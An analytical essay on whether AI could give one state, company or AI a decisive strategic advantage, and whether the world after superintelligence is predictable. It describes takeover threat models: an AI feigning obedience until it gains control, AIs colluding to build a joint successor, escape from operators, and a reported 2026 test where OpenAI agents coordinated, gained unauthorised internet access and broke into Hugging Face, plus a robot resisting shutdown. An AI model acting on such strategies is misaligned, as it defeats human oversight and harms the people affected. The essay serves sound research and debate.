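*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, makes the most detailed case that even a gradual takeoff could produce a winner. Kokotajlo accepted Paul Christiano's prediction of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast, then looked at how much a technological lead had mattered in the past. Steamships with iron hulls made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he guessed that the Germany of 1939 could probably have defeated the entire world of 1910.

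If a 30-year lead was enough then, he reasoned, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough when everything moves 10 to 100 times as fast. He put the chance that one project or AI would be able to take over the world at 30 percent or more. The speed matters a great deal, because a four-month lead equals about 33 years of industrial progress at 100 times the old pace but only about three years at 10 times.

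Germany in 1939 also had factories, trained soldiers and thirty years' progress in every field. An AI company with a lead in software has neither factories nor soldiers and may be ahead in only one field, so the historical comparison favours a state more than a company.

The usual objection to Kokotajlo's argument is that ideas spread. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and expertise. Kokotajlo answered that one AI project can keep its secrets much more easily than a whole economy can. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. He imagined the leading companies "going quiet", living on money from investors or governments and keeping their discoveries to themselves while still using everything that others published.

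He later found a serious mistake in his argument, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. If a company has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains access to 100 new ideas a year, the company is a year ahead. If the pace of discovery everywhere rises tenfold, the same 100 ideas put it only about five weeks ahead.

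The four-month calculation has the same weakness, because it assumes that the rival stays four months behind as progress speeds up. If both projects get most of their new ideas from a common pool, the leader may still be only 1.26 times as capable as its rival when capability starts doubling every month. The four-month lead would then have shrunk to about ten days.

The assumption is reasonable if the leader makes its own progress. Kokotajlo compared the two projects to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second stays three seconds behind. Public ideas act like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. He still thought that a company with about 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage, though he gave no calculation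 for that figure. A company whose AI did nearly all its research could well exceed 30 percent, which makes AI's share of research more important here than the size of the lead.

Current estimates put the best closed models a few months ahead of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the gap had averaged four months since January. On its index of capabilities, the gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an estimate of three months from October 2025, so the gap had widened slightly. By October 2026, open models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, which are more relevant to a struggle for power than most skills.

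These figures do not measure the gap between the two leading closed developers, which may be smaller. They also cover only released models, and Chan and colleagues point out that companies use new systems internally first. The gap between a company's best model and the best model available to everyone is therefore probably larger than Epoch's figures suggest.

Rivals keep up partly because leaders sell their products. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) notes that anyone with paid access to a model can train another model on its output. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how scores rose with more computing per answer, made such systems easier to copy. A company could protect its lead by no longer selling or announcing its models, but it would give up revenue that a competitor might collect and spend on computers.

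Automation might also prevent leaks. In a discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that if AI did all the work, eventually no human would know the important secrets, so spies would have nobody to recruit. The reader also expected the leader's defences against hacking to improve faster than its rivals' attacks. This works only if the AIs themselves do not leak secrets, and in the summer of 2026 they could not be relied on to protect them. Chan and colleagues report that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test, coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

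### The slower world's factories

A superintelligence in a data centre would need other people's chips, power stations, laboratories and workers. Most of the world's factories would be outside the leading country. Forethought therefore expects that American AI systems would teach, for example, German workers to build better robots in German factories. If several AI companies competed for the work, the German firms might keep most of the profit. The robots would also be in Germany and could build the next generation there.

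Such a delay helps rivals. If a leader needs two years to build enough robots to act without human help, a rival four months behind will have had a similar system for twenty months by the time the leader is ready.

The leader might not need to wait for factories, because people would help it for money. Companies already build data centres for AI developers, and they would probably build robots too. Some routes to power also involve little manufacturing. Chan and colleagues name cyberspace as a place where a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and warn that people with secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade key decision-makers. But AI could speed up cyber defence as much as cyber attack, since both are digital.

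RAND, an American research organisation, has modelled the economic side of such a contest, using two competing economies to show when a temporary technological lead becomes a lasting constraint on a rival. The model tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their technology, how intensively they use it, their hardware and sometimes their capital. This is more useful than a single score for capability, because a country could be far ahead in the quality of its AI and still lose ground to a rival that had more chips or used AI in more factories.

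### Sabotage and deterrence

A government that believes its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage has a strong reason to interfere, even before it knows whether the argument is sound. Many people in the debate already believe the argument's third step. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay on the contest with China, states flatly that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage, and concludes that the survival of the free world is at stake. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) expects the race between the United States and China to intensify as AGI comes closer.

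Hendrycks and colleagues based a theory of deterrence on this reason, calling it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under this theory, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that sabotage is feasible because data centres are large, hot and hard to bury, most AI companies have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. A government could start with small disruptions and escalate if the project continued.

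Under this scheme, a rival would attack the project before it succeeded, whereas nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation. The rival would therefore not need weapons that survive a first strike, and it might not matter whether the victim could identify the attacker.

Critics have raised several difficulties, and Hendrycks and Khoja answer them in turn:

- **The contestants are too close.** Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either country could gain a decisive advantage, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state with fully automated AI research might leap ahead. The four-month calculation supports them if doubling times become very short and the rival cannot draw on the same ideas.
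- **A takeoff may be too fast to stop.** David Abecassis suggests that the decisive phase could last days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years.
- **The threat may not deter.** Iskander Rehman and others at RAND observe that a state loses about as much by stopping its project as by having a rival wreck it, so it may as well carry on. The reply is that sabotage would still slow the project down and force the state to spend money on protection.
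- **Nobody knows where the line is.** Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as a line that should trigger disruption, and argue that a somewhat vague threat can still work. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would provoke a nuclear response.

The replies to the first two objections are in tension. Deterrence by sabotage is needed only if a takeoff is fast enough for a lead of months to bring dominance, but it works only if the takeoff is slow enough for rivals to notice and act. Some range of speeds may well meet both conditions, but nobody knows how wide it is. It is also harder than it sounds to tell when the proposed line has been crossed. AI's share of research at Anthropic has risen in steps, and a foreign government watching a similar rise would have to decide at what percentage to attack.

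Sabotage can also help the leader. A project with the best cyber tools could widen its lead by slowing its rivals' research or damaging their computers. Whether sabotage prevents a singleton or helps create one therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from slightly better AI.

### How a state could win

A state already has land, tax revenue, an army and the power to command companies inside its borders. Christiano, who is generally sceptical about a single winner, agreed with Kokotajlo that a major power might pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily. He doubted that a smaller entity such as a company could.

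Forethought describes a way for a state to win without a war. Economies now grow roughly exponentially, so if two countries grow at the same rate, the ratio between their outputs stays constant. If AI makes growth rates rise with the size of the economy, the bigger country's share of their combined output increases. Suppose one country produces 60 percent of the world's output, the rest produce 40 percent, and each side's growth rate is proportional to its own output. When the leader's output has grown tenfold, the rest's has grown only 2.5-fold, and the leader's share is 86 percent. When the leader's output has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98 percent.

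To outgrow the rest of the world, the leader has to start with more than half of world output. The United States produces about a quarter, and at that share the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Forethought thinks a lead in AI might take the United States past half, and notes that it and its allies together already produce more than that. Cutting off trade would hurt the leader, because no country makes everything it needs. The United States would have to reinvent the chip-making machines made by the Dutch company ASML. But a temporary loss might seem small if the economy later doubled every year.

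The spread of technology is a bigger problem. A country behind the leader can copy what the leader had to invent, which is how Japan and China caught up quickly in the twentieth century. To prevent copying, the American government would have to stop its companies from selling many of their best products abroad, including to friendly democracies. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. A group of allies that already restricts exports of AI chips seems the most likely to try.

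A bloc that could outgrow its rivals would itself be at risk of splitting. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Some partners might foresee this and refuse to begin. A shared ideology might hold the bloc together, and a single country would face less risk because its government could prevent a breakaway.

Economic dominance would also need to outlast the period of rapid growth, because the others could catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. Forethought suggests that the leader might secure its position by taking the resources of the solar system, where it could collect far more energy than the billionth of the sun's output that reaches the Earth. Even if its share of these resources only matched its share of the world economy, its temporary lead would become permanent.

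Even 98 percent of the world's output would not give the leader control over a country with nuclear weapons, such as North Korea. To be a singleton, the leader would also have to be able to neutralise such weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with sole access to superintelligence might manage this.

### How a company could win

Forethought imagines a company that gains a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its research first and then buying most of the world's AI chips. The company would start out controlling nearly all the world's high-quality thinking but hardly any of the world's machines and buildings, which are worth about $400 trillion.

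Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of robots and factories and has nine months before a competitor catches up. If the robots and factories can double their own number every month, the company ends with $512 trillion of them, more than everyone else combined. But Forethought estimated that doubling would take about a year just after AGI. At that rate, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need more than eight years to pass $400 trillion. Forethought later judged faster doubling more plausible because the company would have the much stronger AI that follows a software intelligence explosion, but it still calls the scenario unlikely.

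The company's own government is a more immediate obstacle than any foreign one, since it can send inspectors, break up the monopoly or seize the data centres. A company might avoid this by taking control of the government. In his answer to Christiano, Kokotajlo pictured a company winning over the American state through lobbying and activism backed by better technology, along with some underhand methods, rather than fighting the American army.

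A small group inside a government or company could also attempt an AI-enabled coup, using AI to do work that would normally require many human supporters. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to obey. Chan and colleagues warn that this check weakens as AI takes over the functions of the state. If AI systems run the drones and the tax office, whoever controls those systems needs far fewer people to cooperate.

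A coup by itself would give the plotters only the power of the country they seized, but it would remove one obstacle to dominating the world. A democracy is unlikely to sustain the effort needed to block the spread of technology, because its companies and voters want to trade. Forethought points out that a small group with obedient AIs running the government and the economy could impose that effort.

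### How an AI could win

If the AI does not obey its developers, neither the company nor the state wins. The AI would start with no territory and no legal rights, and people could switch off its computers. Its best strategy might be to keep working for its developers until they had given it enough control. Kokotajlo usually imagined that a company's own AIs would take it over first, and that the company would then gain influence over the government by ordinary means.

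Many copies of an AI may share the same goals, so they would have less reason than human conspirators to betray one another. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face show that separate copies can coordinate without being told to. But they were trying to do well on a test and were nowhere near able to resist a government.

Sabotage that might stop a state would also be less useful against an AI that had spread beyond its operators' computers. Rivals can bomb a data centre if they know which one matters, but such an AI would present no single target. But foreign governments might find it easier to cooperate against an AI that had escaped human control than against one another.

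### Many systems and a possible merger

In 2019 Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI would more naturally develop as a large collection of services than as a single agent with goals of its own. One service might design chips and another might test software, and people could combine them without building such an agent. Hanson likewise expects many systems that specialise and trade with one another, as firms do, so no project needs to do everything itself.

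In such a world, the leader in one service would depend on the leaders in others, which would make it much harder to turn a lead into world domination. But somebody may combine the services into an agent because an agent is more useful, and AI companies already sell such agents.

Weaker projects might unite against the leader. Kokotajlo thought this would be difficult, because progress in AI depends on a few gifted people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would be another project that could win. That is true, but a coalition of sixty countries that divides power among its members would be a very different winner from a company with one chief executive.

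AIs could also form a coalition. Suppose two AIs are equally determined to control the world's resources, one has a 60 percent chance of winning a war between them, and the war would destroy half the resources. By fighting, the stronger can expect 30 percent of the original resources and the weaker 20 percent. If they split everything 60 to 40 without a war, both get twice as much. Each would still have to trust the other to keep the bargain. They might solve this problem by designing a new AI together, inspecting it, and handing control to it.

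In *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario, the leading company begins three to nine months ahead of its competitors. In one ending, the most advanced American and Chinese AIs agree on a joint successor that replaces them both. Neither needs a decisive strategic advantage over the other, so a singleton could arise this way even if every objection to a single winner were correct. Governments that relied on the rivalry between the two AIs for safety would lose that protection when the AIs made their deal.

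## Does superhuman intelligence make the future unknowable?

If nobody can predict anything after superhuman intelligence arrives, there is little point in asking who would control the world afterwards. But people who call that future unknowable may mean several different things:

- The equations that described past progress will break down.
- Events will move faster than people can forecast them.
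- People will be unable to foretell the actions of an agent smarter than themselves.
- People will be unable to understand how such an agent thinks.
- No forecast about the world after that point will be better than any other.

Vinge's early phrase "completely unknowable" fits only the strongest claim, that no forecast is better than any other. The other claims are weaker, and some are much easier to believe.

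### Broken equations and fast events

Vinge encountered the problem while writing fiction. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, opens with a passage in which he recalls that he never wrote his story about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge went on to describe a singularity as "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". Here he was claiming only that the old models fail, since new ones would be useless if nothing could be predicted.

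Any equation that reaches infinity at a finite date breaks down there, but its failure invalidates only the forecasts that depend on it. Demographers kept forecasting world population after it stopped following Kremer's curve. However, they had data on falling birth rates, and nobody has data from a world with superhuman minds.

A forecast is also useless if it takes longer to prepare than the events it covers. Mathematicians experienced something like this in the autumn of 2026. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by one of its models. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently no human had understood more than a few of the proofs. Six weeks later, someone at a dinner suggested to him that AI would need several more years to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Aaronson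 warned against being sure, and woke the next morning to news of a proof, as he describes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

One reader of his blog was not surprised, having bet that someone would settle the hypothesis by the end of 2027. A single successful bet is weak evidence that the result was predictable, since some reader of a popular blog will have predicted almost anything. But AI had already proved a weaker version of the hypothesis with most of the same consequences, which was a visible warning.

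Finney (1998), a participant in the mailing-list discussion of Vinge's ideas, expected new ideas to leave laboratories far faster than society could absorb them. He feared a "social shear" between people who rushed ahead and people who held back. Hanson replied that this was nothing new, because there had always been more ideas than anyone could carry out. If Hanson was right, forecasters who study hospitals or housing will have more time than those who study mathematics.

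How far ahead a forecaster can usefully predict depends on how fast the forecaster works as well as how fast events move. If history ran ten times as fast, a trend that used to hold for twenty years would hold for two, and an analyst who needed a year to study it would have at most a year left to use the result. An analyst with AI assistance might need only a week. Fast change will probably shorten the range of useful forecasts a great deal, but not to zero.

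### Predicting a better chess player

Yudkowsky's idea of "Vingean uncertainty" gives the best argument that people cannot predict a smarter agent's actions. IBM's Deep Blue program beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself. You presumably can't play that well, so you can't predict its moves. Its programmers couldn't either, because they had to give up that ability to build something that played better than they did.

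Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts the argument to activities too complicated for anyone to do perfectly. A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could not do better than draw against that child. The article also restricts the argument to people without machine aid, because anyone with a second copy of a chess program can give it the same position and see what move it makes. This would be harder with an AI that reads the news and talks to people, because the copy would need to have seen everything the original had seen.

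You can still predict the outcome of a game when you can't predict your opponent's moves. In an example from Arbital, you are playing chess against Deep Blue, which has 20 legal moves. You have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a 5 percent chance. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your percentages. Your predictions for the next move are the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

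You would also react differently to a surprising move depending on which program made it. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought very unlikely, you probably missed something and your position is worse than you believed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Your beliefs about how the game will end therefore include information that your beliefs about each move don't. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could trace every line of play and would not have this gap.

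### Forecasting the winner

Chess organisations rate players on the Elo scale, which turns the gap between two ratings into a forecast. If the stronger player's rating is D points higher, that player's expected score is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half.

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
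| 800 | 0.99 |

With a rating gap of 800 points, the stronger player should score about 99 points in a hundred games, for example by winning 98 and drawing two. A spectator who barely knows the rules can make this forecast from the ratings alone, without predicting any of the moves. A wider gap makes the forecast safer, even though it also makes the stronger player's moves harder for the weaker one to anticipate.

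Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can predict that the car will reach the airport without being able to predict whether it will turn left or right at any junction. You could make the same prediction if your friend lived in a different part of town, because you only need to know that your friend wants you to catch the flight and can find the way. A reader commented that this wasn't mysterious, since if someone sets a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather.

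Forecasts of this kind require two things that people may not have with a superintelligence. The first is knowledge of its goal. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because the rules of chess define winning and they wrote the code that searched for wins. Developers train today's leading models instead of writing out their goals, so they are less sure what the models will pursue. If your friend secretly plans to kidnap you, you will predict the wrong destination even if you judge their driving skill correctly.

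Predicting who will win also requires a large gap in ability. When two game-playing programs have equal ratings, each has an expected score of 0.5, and a human spectator cannot predict the winner. If several superintelligences of similar strength had different goals, people might be unable to predict which would prevail.

Chess is also confined to a board. A novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might do there but, as Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out, does know that the program won't reach out and upset the board. An AI agent with internet access is not confined in this way. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test in 2026 did something like upsetting the board, and most of the damage such systems could do would come from actions outside the task people thought the systems were doing.

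The chess argument therefore shows that people cannot predict a superhuman agent's exact actions in complicated settings. Whether they can predict the results of those actions depends on how much they know about the agent.

### A proof of unpredictability

Roman Yampolskiy turned the chess argument into a formal impossibility claim in *Unpredictability of AI*. He argues that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to achieve its goals, even if they know the goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

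The proof is only a few sentences long but assumes a lot, including that any two agents who can make the same decisions are equally smart. If an honest superintelligence published its plans and stuck to them, readers could predict what it would do, and copy some of it, without becoming any smarter. The proof works only if the person predicting has no help from the AI, a copy of it or any other machine.

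The argument also rules out only perfect prediction. Someone could correctly predict 99 percent of a superintelligence's decisions without contradiction, because they would not be making all the same decisions. The other 1 percent might include the most important decision or only trivial ones. Yampolskiy accepts that people may be able to predict better than chance, and says unpredictability only limits how well they can do.

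Yampolskiy suggests that surprise should grow roughly in proportion to the difference in intelligence between the agent and the person predicting it. This is reasonable for chess moves, but chess results become less surprising as the gap in skill widens. Nobody is surprised when a player loses to an opponent rated 800 points higher. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky on this contrast between actions and outcomes but does not account for it in his own rule of thumb.

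He compares his result to Rice's theorem, which shows that no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will behave in a given way. Engineers can still prove that one particular program does what it should, especially if they wrote it with the proof in mind. The theorem also has nothing to do with intelligence, because it applies to unintelligent programs as well as intelligent ones.

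Some processes are unpredictable to everybody. AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom has grown by a factor of about 240 million and is as large as the disks. A superintelligence could not measure the ball's position more finely than the size of an atom, so it could not predict the ball's path further ahead than a person with the same measurements and enough time to calculate. If its plans depended on processes like this, it would not know its own future actions either.

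Even here, rough forecasts are possible. As another reader of Yudkowsky's post observed, the ball still ends up in the hole at the bottom.

### Goldfish and butterflies

Vinge compared people to goldfish to support the claim that people could not understand superhuman minds. A goldfish does not know what its owner does all day and could not understand an explanation.

Hanson objected in 1998 that this argument assumes no creature can understand a more intelligent one. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought. People have language, which lets them describe a vast range of things, including kinds of mind that do not exist yet. They have also developed sciences of the mind, from psychology to computer science. Even a stupid computer can work with almost any idea if someone explains it in enough detail, so Hanson saw little reason to think that people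 could not grasp the general nature of a more intelligent mind. Groups of people also manage systems that none of their members fully understands. He expected the future to become gradually harder to foresee the further ahead people looked, as it always had, with no point beyond which they could foresee nothing.

Hanson's argument gives good reason to think that the step from goldfish to people was of a special kind, but it does not rule out another step of that kind. He accepted that the best account of future minds might need concepts that nobody has yet, and he was confident that people could learn them. His argument does not prove that they could. A person with unlimited time and paper could follow any calculation a computer makes, but real people forget the early steps of a long calculation before they reach the end.

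Finney took the comparison with lower animals more literally and found it less discouraging than it seemed. Insects probably understand nothing, but their behaviour embodies a simple model of the world that helps them deal with people. Butterflies avoid large animals, which helps them escape people who try to catch them. Fleas and cockroaches have lived off humanity for thousands of years. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict simple things about superhuman minds while failing to understand nearly all of their thoughts.

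This is only a modest comfort. A butterfly that avoids the net cannot foresee that somebody will build houses on its meadow, which matters far more to it and its descendants. Similarly, people might correctly predict the events they can conceive of and still be ruined by one that was beyond their understanding.

Bostrom also distinguished predicting the future from understanding it. Suppose a superintelligence sets out to fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible. People might correctly predict this and still be unable to imagine what the pleasures would feel like. They would know a good deal about the future, even though its experiences could be as strange to them as human life is to a goldfish.

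### Following proofs that no person found

The mathematics of 2026 provides a test of the goldfish analogy. No goldfish could follow a human proof, even with unlimited time and help. If the analogy held between people and the AI systems of 2026, people could not follow the systems' proofs.

Aaronson and Andris Ambainis published a conjecture in 2009 about the limits of quantum computers. Most of the dramatic advantages of quantum computers depend on hidden patterns in the input, and the conjecture implies that quantum computers have no dramatic advantage for yes-or-no questions about random data. The conjecture is about polynomials, which are formulas built by adding and multiplying variables. Suppose a polynomial takes zeros and ones as inputs, its value lies between 0 and 1, and that value varies enough from input to input. Then, according to the conjecture, at least one of the variables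 must noticeably influence the value.

A polynomial can describe how likely a quantum computer is to answer yes. An ordinary computer can find the likely answer by reading the most influential piece of data, working out which remaining piece is the most influential, reading that one, and so on until the rest hardly matter. This does not take enormously more steps than the quantum computer needs.

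On November 6, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) that a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model had found a proof. Two days later, Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. Four computer scientists at MIT and Stanford had already written an exposition. Aaronson had not yet understood the proof himself, and remarked that he was no longer an expert on his own conjecture.

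The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture looked much more like the work of an alien mind. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, had worked on it since about 2009. On the night OpenAI released its proof, she found much of it unclear and called its central construction "alien craziness". She studied it for weeks with colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture, and with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. By October 30, according to *Podcast about the Topic* (2026), another of Aaronson's posts, she probably understood the proof as well as anyone and had given two talks on it. She now called the construction "Hadamard with a noise test", a name that links it to an error-correcting code specialists have known for decades.

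Some of the original difficulty was just bad writing. Moshkovitz complained of irrelevant citations, and of claims so scattered that she could piece them together only by asking an AI. This is a serious problem for the goldfish analogy, because people can learn from an explanation, and the machines that produce baffling work can also help explain it.

Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because every step of a proof has to follow rules that people can check, while a plan to win a war or run an economy need not come with a derivation. Following a finished proof is also easier than understanding how the AI thought of it. These systems were superhuman at some kinds of mathematics but were not superintelligent, and a superintelligence might have ideas that no explanation could convey to people.

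People may also fall behind even if they can understand everything they encounter. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came with 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A mathematician who read one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would finish in about 24 years. Aaronson expects mathematicians will probably need years to explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

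Until then, they can know that the theorem is true without knowing why. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) says that believing a result because Lean has checked it is basically an appeal to authority. Only about 45 percent of OpenAI's 722 papers came with any Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), so people have to judge the others by reading them or by trusting some other machine.

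The goldfish analogy is therefore wrong about the AI of 2026 and unproven for the superhuman minds Vinge imagined. The more immediate danger is that machines will produce ideas faster than people have time to study them, even when people could understand them.

### Can one forecast still be better than another?

In 1998 the physicist Michael Nielsen concluded that by "unknowable" Vinge must mean "unpredictable". An event is predictable to some degree if there is reason to think some outcomes are more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but there was good reason to think it very likely. The future would be completely unpredictable only if people had to give every possible future the same probability. Nielsen thought it ridiculous to claim that no useful prediction was possible, though he expected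 predictions to become much less reliable.

To give every future the same probability, you must first choose a list of futures, and there is no neutral way to choose one. Suppose you list two, one in which people stay in charge and one in which AI takes over. Each gets a probability of one half. If you then split the second into rule by one AI and rule by many, the probability that people stay in charge falls to one third, though you have learned nothing about the world.

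Bostrom's objection also applies to a believer in complete unpredictability who refuses to give any probabilities. He called Unpredictability a very strong claim because it means that people do not know what lies beyond the singularity and cannot find out. If so, nobody has a reason to try to make the singularity go well, because nobody can tell whether an action makes a good outcome more or less likely.

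Bostrom worried that calling the future unknowable discourages people from thinking about it. The claim may still be true, but this objection is a problem for anyone who makes it and also recommends preparing for the future, as Vinge did when he asked how people might guide events so that they survived. Hanson shared Bostrom's worry, though he wrote in *Singularity* that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally.

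Experts' guesses about open mathematical problems show that people can sometimes predict a result without knowing how to reach it. Aaronson and Ambainis correctly believed their conjecture for 17 years without knowing how to prove it. But many of Aaronson's colleagues were extremely confident about the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly the work of multiplying two square tables of numbers grows with their size. They thought it was 2, so doubling the length of each side would multiply the work by about four. OpenAI's model proved in November 2026 that the exponent is 9/4, which makes the factor about 4.8.

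In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson recalls doubting his colleagues' confidence without a strong argument that they were wrong. A handful of conjectures is too few to tell how good such forecasts are in general. But a forecaster who had given the popular answer a 70 percent chance would have done better than one who gave it 99 percent, so some forecasts were better than others even on a question that nobody could answer.

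Some forecasts can still be better than others even if equations break down, events move too fast for people to follow, and a smarter agent's moves are impossible to predict. A weak chess player watching a fast game between a grandmaster and a far stronger program can't rely on the usual rules of thumb about good moves. The moves come too quickly to analyse or predict, and some may make no sense even after the game. The spectator can still name the likely winner, because the ratings are public and both sides want to win. To forecast the world after a singularity, people would need similar knowledge of the abilities and goals of the agents in it.

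## What can be forecast about the world after a singularity?

Some forecasts about the world after a singularity follow from physics or mathematics, so they hold regardless of what its inhabitants want or how intelligent they are. Others assume that the inhabitants have stable goals, that they compete, or that one set of values has won. Each assumption lets a forecaster predict more, but it may be false.

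### Limits that intelligence does not change

If present physics is right, no signal can travel faster than light. This limit matters more to fast minds than to slow ones. Light takes about 0.13 seconds to travel along the Earth's surface to the far side and back, which a mind thinking a million times as fast as a person would experience as a day and a half. A message to the nearest star and its reply take about 8.5 years, or 8.5 million years of such a mind's thinking. A ruler on Earth therefore couldn't run distant colonies from day to day, and would have to send its instructions with the colonists and rely on them to obey.

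The speed of light also ends exponential growth in resources. A civilisation that spreads in all directions at a constant speed fills a sphere, whose volume grows with the cube of its radius. Between year 100 and year 200 of the expansion, the volume within reach grows eightfold, while an economy that doubled its use of materials every year would need about 10^30 times as much.

A superintelligence could get more computation out of each kilogram of matter, but only up to a physical limit. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd calculates what a one-kilogram computer could do if it turned all its mass into usable energy. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for one distinguishable state to change into another, and more energy shortens this time. A system with energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For one kilogram,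 this is about 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. The machine would hold about 10^31 bits at a temperature of a billion degrees.

Lloyd assumed that an ordinary computer of his day performed about 10^10 operations a second, which was about 40 powers of ten below his limit. Closing that gap takes about 133 doublings, which would take roughly 250 years at the pace of Moore's law, or about eleven years if the speed doubled every month.

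Lloyd warns that engineers may never get near these limits. He also considers a computer squeezed into a black hole, but whether one could work depends on a theory of quantum gravity that nobody had. These difficulties only make the true limits lower. For a computer to exceed the limits Lloyd calculated, well-tested physics would have to be wrong.

Mathematics sets limits too. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Other problems are solvable but take far too long. For chess generalised to boards of any size, computer scientists have proved that the time needed to work out who wins from any given position grows exponentially with the size of the board.

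Exponential growth soon makes a problem too large for any computer. Lloyd calculated in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the universe can have performed no more than about 10^120 operations since it began. Trying every combination of just 400 yes-or-no choices would take more than that.

These proofs are easy to misuse because they concern exact answers in the worst case. Chess programs beat every human without solving chess. For many practical problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities, the usual argument for hardness also assumes that P does not equal NP, meaning that some answers are easy to check but hard to find. A superintelligence that couldn't find the shortest route might still find one only 1 percent longer, which would be good enough for most delivery companies.

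### Goals that most agents would share

Physical limits rule out some outcomes, but we can't use them to predict what anyone will do. The best-known attempt to predict an agent's behavior without knowing its goals starts with what it would need to achieve them. *Instrumental Convergence*, a web page that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, compares AIs with different goals to drivers with different destinations, nearly all of whom need fuel.

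The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), where he defined "drives" as tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot that cares only about playing chess. It has a reason to resist being switched off, because it would then play no more chess. It also has a reason to protect its goal, because if somebody changed it, the robot's future self would work for something else. The robot could play better with more matter and energy, and it has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts to get them.

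Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, added better technology to the list and considered whether modest goals would be safer. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could always use more resources to recheck the count after making them. Each check is less useful than the last, but the agent will continue unless another action would serve its goal better.

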